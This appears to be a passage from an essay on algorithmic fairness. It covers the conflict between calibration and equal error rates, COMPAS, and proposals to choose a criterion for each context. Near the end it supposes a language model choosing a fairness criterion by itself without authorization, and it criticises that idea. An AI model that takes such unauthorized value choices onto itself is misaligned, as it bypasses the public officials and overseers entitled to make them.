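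Fleisher also warns against changing the evidence of unfairness without reducing the unfairness itself. For example, a developer could equalize COMPAS's false positive rates by raising white defendants' scores. On ProPublica's counts, this would flag about 318 more white defendants who had no new arrest, and it would not help any Black defendants.

### If one criterion drops out

Suppose fairness requires calibration but not equal error rates. In the running example, A's negatives would still get higher calibrated scores on average than B's, but that would not make the scores unfair, whether a formula or a language model produced them. A's negatives could still object to biased policing, a badly chosen cutoff or careless predictions, but a court could deal with those problems directly.

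Suppose fairness requires equal error rates but not calibration. A court could then use a separate cutoff for each group. Its flags would be more reliable for one group than for another, but that difference would not be unfair in itself. It would still have practical effects because, as Morgan and Pass showed, a judge who knew a defendant's group could have a reason to treat the same flag differently.

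Fairness might also require neither criterion. The coins and the lead example make this plausible for yes-or-no decisions. If so, the table of counts alone could never show that a procedure is unfair. An auditor would also have to find out how the procedure treats similar people and whether it could have been more accurate.

If fairness requires both criteria, every imperfect procedure is unfair whenever base rates differ, even one that reports each person's exact risk and that no one could improve without new information. Anyone who accepts this must say either that people can be treated unfairly when nobody could have treated them better, or that the court should not make the prediction at all.

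## Does choosing a criterion for each context escape the conflict?

Fairness might require calibration for some decisions and equal error rates for others, but never both for the same decision. If so, a hospital and a court could each meet the criterion that suits its work, and the theorems would rule out only a combination that no decision requires.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* matches a fairness criterion to each of three kinds of decision. A screening test leads to a closer look, so equal false negative rates may be what matters. In a detention decision, a false positive means jailing someone who would not have offended, so equal false positive rates matter most. A doctor who applies one threshold to every patient's risk score needs the score to be calibrated.

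This sorting doesn't require a formula. An experienced official can often tell which kind of mistake would do the most harm, and a language model with good judgment might too. If the right criterion depends on the context, rather than being the same everywhere, Northpointe's test and ProPublica's test can both have a proper use.

### Guides for choosing a criterion

Several guides are meant to help developers choose a fairness criterion. In *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI*, Ruf and Detyniecki (2021) present the Fairness Compass, which they say makes the choice "a simple, straightforward procedure". The flowchart in *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) uses twelve considerations, including whether base rates are equal, whether false positives or false negatives matter more, and whether the model is generative. *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (2022) recommends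 predictive parity for risk assessments in health care and supply chains, because people who later act on a score need it to mean the same thing for every group.

*Group Fairness in Prediction-Based Decision Making* (Baumann and Heitz, 2022) derives the criteria from a single moral principle, "fair equality of chances", which Loi, Herlitz and Heidari had proposed earlier. A developer first names the benefit a decision distributes, and then the feature, if any, that justifies giving some people more of it. People alike in that feature should receive the same benefit on average, whatever their group.

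The criterion depends on what justifies unequal benefits. If nothing does, the principle requires statistical parity, an equal share of favorable decisions in each group. If people's actual outcomes justify them, it requires equal error rates. If the outcome is itself the benefit and the decision justifies receiving it, the principle requires decisions to be equally reliable across groups.

For decisions to jail or release defendants, Baumann and Heitz treat release as the benefit and future behavior as the justification. They argue that only wrongful detention raises a fairness problem, so they require equal false positive rates and ignore differences in false negative rates. They trained a model on the COMPAS data, and its most accurate single cutoff gave false positive rates of 35 percent for Black defendants and 21 percent for white defendants. Cutoffs of 0.51 for Black defendants and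 0.44 for white defendants brought both groups' false positive rates to 30 percent and lowered accuracy from 66.8 to 66.2 percent.

A principle like this answers the charge that switching criteria is arbitrary. The criterion changes only when the benefit or its justification changes.

### Criteria for distorted records

Context can also mean how the data came about. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, start from counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person would have received the same decision as a member of another group. Nobody can observe that directly, so they work out which observable criterion is equivalent to it under different distortions of the data:

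| Distortion | Example | Equivalent criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | Police are more likely to record crimes by one group | Statistical parity |
| Selection on the outcome | Illness and income both affect who gets a lab test | Error-rate balance |
| Selection on the predictors | Financial records and group membership both affect who uses a bank | Calibration |

The lab test shows how the matching works. Suppose a poorer and a richer group each have 1,000 people, 200 of them ill, and a procedure would flag 70 percent of the ill people and 30 percent of the healthy people in both groups. Everyone who is ill gets a lab test, as does everyone healthy in the richer group, but only a quarter of the healthy people in the poorer group do. The base rate in the hospital's records is then 50 percent for the poorer group and 20 percent for the richer one. In those records, 70 percent of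 the flagged people in the poorer group are ill, compared with 36.8 percent in the richer group. Among all people, tested or not, the figure is 36.8 percent in both groups. The false positive and false negative rates are 30 percent for both groups, in the records and among all people, because they don't depend on how many healthy people are included.

Requiring flags in these records to be equally reliable for both groups would make the procedure treat the groups differently for no good reason. Equal error rates are the right test here, as Anthis and Veitch's result predicts.

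In all three settings, Anthis and Veitch assume that group membership does not affect the true outcome. Without the distortion, the base rates would be equal, and a counterfactually fair procedure would satisfy all three criteria. Choosing a criterion for each setting therefore avoids the conflict, but only because the groups' base rates differ in the records and not in reality.

The criteria still conflict within the records. Anthis and Veitch distorted census income data in each of the three ways and built a counterfactually fair predictor for each version. Each predictor met the matching criterion to within half a percentage point and missed the other two by 8 to 82 points.

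The assumption fails if past discrimination has made one group poorer and poverty makes rearrest more likely. The base rates then really differ, and the matching no longer applies. Anthis and Veitch acknowledge this limit and hope later work can go beyond it.

Real data can also have several distortions at once. Police record only some crimes, and researchers can see rearrests only among people whom judges released, a decision that may depend on both race and criminal record. Under Anthis and Veitch's own theorem, data with both distortions match none of the three criteria.

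### What stays unequal

When base rates really differ, choosing one criterion for a context does not make the other hold there. Here is how the three kinds of decision would look for groups A and B of the running example:

| Decision | What is equal in both groups | What still differs |
|---|---|---|
| Screening test | False negative rate of 30% | 30% of healthy people in A get a needless second look, compared with 7.5% in B |
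| Detention | False positive rate of 30% | Flags are right 70% of the time in A and 36.8% in B |
| Risk score for a doctor | Calibration | Healthy people have an average score of 0.42 in A and 0.12 in B |

Each of these differences harms someone. Under the detention rule, the court needlessly jails 240 people from B, compared with 60 if the flags were equally reliable, and nobody in A gains from the change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports a similar loss in a simulation, where equalizing the false positive rates cut the share of correct flags in the group with the lower base rate from 68.5 to 53.9 percent.

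With Baumann and Heitz's cutoffs, a white defendant with an estimated risk of 0.45 goes to jail and a Black defendant with the same estimated risk goes free. If their change in false positive rates is applied to the people in ProPublica's data who had no new arrest, about 90 fewer Black defendants and about 134 more white defendants would be needlessly jailed, so more people overall would suffer the harm that the criterion is supposed to distribute fairly.

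### Pooling the contexts

A second objection looks at all the contexts together. Suppose an agency makes two kinds of decision, each about 1,000 people from A and 1,000 from B, with the usual base rates of 50 and 20 percent. It uses predictive parity for one kind and error-rate balance for the other, and misses 30 percent of positives throughout:

| | False positive rate, A | False positive rate, B | Positive predictive value, A | Positive predictive value, B |
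|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions with predictive parity | 30% | 7.5% | 70% | 70% |
| Decisions with error-rate balance | 30% | 30% | 70% | 36.8% |
| All decisions together | 30% | 18.75% | 70% | 48.3% |

Neither criterion holds for the agency's decisions as a whole. The theorems imply that at least one must fail because the pooled base rates still differ, but switching between criteria has made both fail.

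Whether this matters depends on what the decisions have in common. A needless second mammogram and a needless month in jail are such different harms that averaging their rates means little. A person judged by a fair standard in both settings has no obvious complaint about the average.

The pooled figures matter more when someone uses the flags without knowing which decision produced them. If the agency stores every flag in one database under the label "high risk", the label will be right 70 percent of the time for A and 48 percent for B. The pooled figures also matter if the same people face both decisions and the consequences are similar. Negatives from A then receive an average of 0.6 wrongful flags each, compared with 0.375 for negatives from B.

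Narayanan (2026) writes in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that employers use automated personality tests mostly to fill jobs in places like shops and call centers, so lower-income applicants bear most of the harm. This burden spans many decisions, but fairness definitions usually cover one decision-making system at a time, so they cannot measure it.

Pooling can also hide unfairness. Suppose the agency uses predictive parity for both kinds of decision, but the base rates are reversed in the second kind, with 20 percent in A and 50 percent in B. The two groups then have equal pooled base rates, and every other pooled measure is equal too. Yet within each kind of decision, one group's false positive rate is four times the other's. Pooled decisions can therefore fail a criterion without being unfair, and can meet it even when the decisions within each kind are unfair. The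 criteria sacrificed within each context are a more serious problem for the reply.

### One decision, two descriptions

The reply also assumes that each decision belongs to one context, but COMPAS scores were used in two. Judges interpreted them as estimates of risk, much as a doctor would use a risk score, which suggests requiring calibration. They also used the scores to decide whom to detain, which suggests requiring equal false positive rates.

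Reich and Vijaykumar's two-stage method, which computes a risk score and then turns it into a decision, can sometimes achieve both calibrated scores and equal error rates. It cannot do so when a single yes-or-no flag is both the information given to the judge and the decision itself.

Suppose a city uses a model to choose which families a social worker visits. We could accurately describe this as screening for children in danger, in which case equal false negative rates matter most. A parent who has done nothing wrong might, just as accurately, describe the visit as an accusation by the state and want equal false positive rates.

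Baumann and Heitz face the same problem with loans. They suggest that a bank should approve the same share of the people who would repay in each group, because those people deserve credit. In a footnote they add that a loan can harm someone who cannot repay it, and that this harm might need to be distributed fairly too. If so, the criterion becomes equal rates of both kinds of error, even though the lending decision being judged is the same.

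A defender can reply that most decisions have a main purpose, and that the most serious harm should settle the doubtful cases. That is a sensible rule for the social worker's visits if a child could die because a case was missed. But it requires weighing the danger to a child against an intrusion on a family, and people may disagree about how to do that.

### Different people, different criteria

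People in the same context may also want different things. *TL;DS*, a set of notes on a 2018 tutorial by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, lists three points of view on a tool that predicts reoffending. The decision-maker wants to know how many of the people labeled high risk will reoffend. A defendant wants to know how likely they are to be wrongly labeled high risk. Society may ask whether the group of people selected is demographically balanced.

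The original version of the running example would satisfy only the decision-maker, because its flags are equally reliable in both groups. But a defendant who would stay out of trouble is four times as likely to be flagged in A as in B, and the procedure flags half of A and a fifth of B.

The COMPAS dispute arose within a single context. Northpointe and ProPublica were discussing the same defendants, scores and courts, so telling them to choose a criterion for each context would not have settled it.

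A defender of choosing a criterion for each context could give priority to one point of view in each. In a criminal court it might be the defendant's, since the state is threatening their freedom. This is reasonable, but equal false positive rates may require the court to release more people who will commit crimes, and the victims of those crimes also have a stake in the decision.

Another approach is to ask the people concerned. Raghavan describes experiments by Srivastava and colleagues on what non-experts consider fair, and software by Yu and colleagues that lets designers explore the trade-offs. Such studies can show that a criterion matters less to people than researchers assumed. But if people still disagree, a majority vote could impose the burdens of a trade-off on a minority that never accepted them.

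### Who sorts the contexts?

The guides depend on their users' answers. In the twelve-part flowchart, for example, a developer has to decide whether false positives or false negatives deserve more emphasis. ProPublica and Northpointe could both follow the flowchart correctly, give different answers and arrive at different criteria.

The guide *A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making* (2021) concedes that philosophy does not yet offer concise rules for when each criterion applies. *Explaining how your AI system is fair* (2021) proposes justifying a system's fairness criterion to its users by showing them the path through a decision tree that led to it. This proposal assumes that a commonly accepted tree will exist.

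Baumann and Heitz also accept that people may disagree about what the benefit is and what justifies an unequal share of it. Someone who thinks nobody deserves to be jailed because of a forecast would say that nothing justifies unequal detention. The same steps would then lead to statistical parity instead of equal false positive rates.

Anthis and Veitch's matching requires less moral judgment but more knowledge of causes. It also depends on what it would mean for a person to belong to another group. Anthis and Veitch describe Bob, a Black defendant whom a judge or an algorithm rates as high risk. If Bob were white, he might have been born to white parents in the same neighborhood or a different one, or his family history might have differed generations earlier. His record could differ in each version, and they do not try to settle which version is right.

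Narayanan argues that scholars cannot settle such questions for everyone else. In the abstract of his 2018 tutorial, *21 Fairness Definitions and Their Politics*, he calls the search for one true definition unfruitful because technical considerations cannot resolve moral debates. His 2026 essay gives the example of Amazon, which used data on cost and efficiency to choose neighborhoods for free same-day delivery. White residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live where the service was offered. How much of that gap Amazon should close depends on how much responsibility it has for the country's past injustices. People can find a fairness definition to support almost any answer, so Narayanan thinks the question should be settled through democratic politics.

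The essay also draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that officials cannot rank values in the abstract. They find out how much they value freedom relative to security only by choosing between particular policies. His argument supports the idea that the right criterion varies with the decision, but it also counts against a developer or a language model writing the sorting rule in advance.

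Without a rule for choosing a criterion, an institution could look at its results first and then pick one it meets. Miconi observed that a critic can always find a measure by which an imperfect procedure looks biased. Similarly, a defender who can choose the context afterward can often find a measure by which it looks fair. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that institutions state their choice explicitly, justify it, record what it sacrifices and let the people affected challenge it. These steps make abuse harder but do not guarantee agreement.

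### When a forced choice is no dilemma

A defender of the reply can admit all these drawbacks and still deny that they make a decision unfair. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for lunch and come across an injured stranger who needs a lift to the hospital. You can't do both, but you do nothing wrong by missing lunch. In the same way, a court that cannot meet both criteria may act fairly by meeting the more important one.

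Choosing a criterion for each context works well for the doctor's risk score. Healthy people in A have higher scores on average than healthy people in B, but each score is the best available estimate of a patient's risk. Lowering A's scores to close the gap would mislead the doctor about patients in A who are ill.

It also works for many screening tests. In the running example, the two groups have equal false negative rates and equally reliable flags, but 150 healthy people in A and 60 in B get an unnecessary follow-up. If the follow-up is a blood test, that is a small burden compared with the benefit of finding 70 percent of the ill people in each group. The difference in false positive rates is much harder to dismiss if the follow-up is surgery.

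Detention is the hardest of the three cases. The court could equalize false positive rates at 30 percent, which would mean detaining more people in B who would not go on to offend. It could also equalize them at 7.5 percent, but without better predictions it would have to release more people in A who would. Both options satisfy the criterion, so it cannot be used to choose between them, even though they harm different people.

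The defender can still say that the court should choose the least bad option and does nothing wrong by choosing it. But someone the court jails needlessly to equalize a rate has a much stronger complaint than a friend who eats lunch alone. The court would have to show that its reason for equalizing rates outweighs that complaint, and naming the context doesn't show that.

Choosing a criterion for each context therefore works as a moral reply when failing the other criterion does little harm, or when the people harmed could reasonably accept the reason for the harm. It never makes both criteria hold, and it is weakest in the kind of decision that started the debate.

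### Could a language model choose the criterion?

In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024), Anthis, Lum and colleagues argue that nobody can guarantee fairness for a general-purpose language model, even by a single criterion. Their argument starts from the range of people and tasks that such a model deals with, and does not depend on a conflict between criteria.

Researchers usually test a risk tool on the population of one jurisdiction. A general-purpose model has no such target population, and results from one place may not hold in another. In the two counties, for example, the same rule about recent arrests met different criteria. Anthis and colleagues cite a proof by Lechner and colleagues that no nontrivial model can perform fairly on every population it might be used on.

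Different tasks also need different information. A bank may want a model to ignore gender when assessing loan applications. The same model may need information about gender to edit an email about a conflict at work, and about pregnancy to give medical advice. Removing every sensitive characteristic from the model would leave it with too little information to be useful. Removing one only for tasks that should ignore it would take more precision than current training methods allow, according to Anthis and colleagues.

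Combining fair models does not guarantee a fair result either. Suppose an agency acts only when two models both flag someone, and each model wrongly flags 30 percent of the negatives in both group A and group B. If the models wrongly flag the same people in A but err independently on the negatives in B, the combined false positive rate is 30 percent in A and 9 percent in B.

Anthis and colleagues say that they did not develop their argument mathematically and that new frameworks might avoid some of the difficulties. Their conclusion is also about guarantees, so a model could still treat people fairly in a particular hospital or court, and an auditor could check it there.

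Anthis and colleagues also suggest that language models may eventually "obey a general command to enforce context-specific fairness", because they can follow instructions and take account of patterns that their designers never noticed. A model could also help to correct another model's answers, or its own earlier ones. They warn that this could make matters worse if the correcting model has blind spots that its developers don't understand.

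Better models might well become good at recognizing contexts, but that is only part of the task. Suppose a model correctly identifies a detention decision as one that calls for equal false positive rates. It would still lack each group's error rates, which no single case file contains. It might also need a different cutoff for each group, which a model instructed to ignore race could not apply.

The model would also need some authority to choose. Narayanan warns that public agencies often leave the choice of goals to the technologists who build a system, although nobody authorized those technologists to choose. Algorithms for allocating transplant organs prioritized total benefit over considerations such as what patients deserve, apparently without much public debate. A language model that picked a criterion by itself could cause the same kind of shift, one case at a time. This would be easier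 to prevent if officials chose the criterion in public and the model applied it.

### Changing what follows from a prediction

All these choices assume that the decision stays the same. A court that has to distribute needless detention fairly could instead detain fewer people. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, whose work Narayanan describes, asked people to choose between being the victim of various crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention is so grave a harm that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool can identify people with a risk that high. A court that accepted this would stop using such tools to detain people, so it would have no false positives from them to distribute.

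Ben Green proposes a broader change, which he calls substantive algorithmic fairness. As Raghavan explains it, reformers would first identify the inequalities behind a decision and the reforms that could reduce them, and only then ask whether an algorithm would help. Green says this approach can "escape from the impossibility of fairness".

The theorems still apply whenever predictions are imperfect and groups have different base rates. But successful reforms could narrow the difference in base rates, which no choice of criterion can do. If better housing and jobs lowered A's base rate from 50 to 30 percent, a procedure with the same false negative rate and equally reliable flags would wrongly flag 12.9 percent of A's negatives instead of 30 percent. B's rate would still be 7.5 percent. Green concedes that questions about social hierarchies and how to reform them are hard and politically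 contested. Raghavan adds that private companies may have neither the expertise nor the incentive to take them on.

Mayson would keep predicting risk but change how courts respond to it. Past arrest data reflect discriminatory policing, and Mayson argues that no technical correction can remove the distortion. She therefore proposes that courts treat high risk as a sign that a person needs support, rather than as a kind of blame. Chelsea Barabas and colleagues similarly suggest using causal methods to find out why someone is at high risk and what would help.

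In the running example, suppose a flag led to an offer of housing or drug treatment instead of jail. The program would reach 70 percent of the people who need it in each group. It would also make unnecessary offers to 30 percent of A's negatives and 7.5 percent of B's, but those people could decline. The conflict would matter more if places were scarce, because each unnecessary offer could take a place from someone in need. It would matter even more if the help were compulsory and missing an appointment could send a person to jail.

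A prediction of risk may also be a poor guide to who needs help. Narayanan gives the example of two students at high risk of dropping out of college, one because the work is too hard and the other because he plans to start a company. Academic counseling would benefit only the first. The college could try to predict who would benefit instead, but the same arithmetic would apply to that outcome.

Raghavan points out that when base rates differ, any program that predicts who needs support will still have miscalibrated predictions or unequal error rates. But people may find those inequalities less troubling when a mistaken flag leads to an unnecessary offer of help instead of a punishment.
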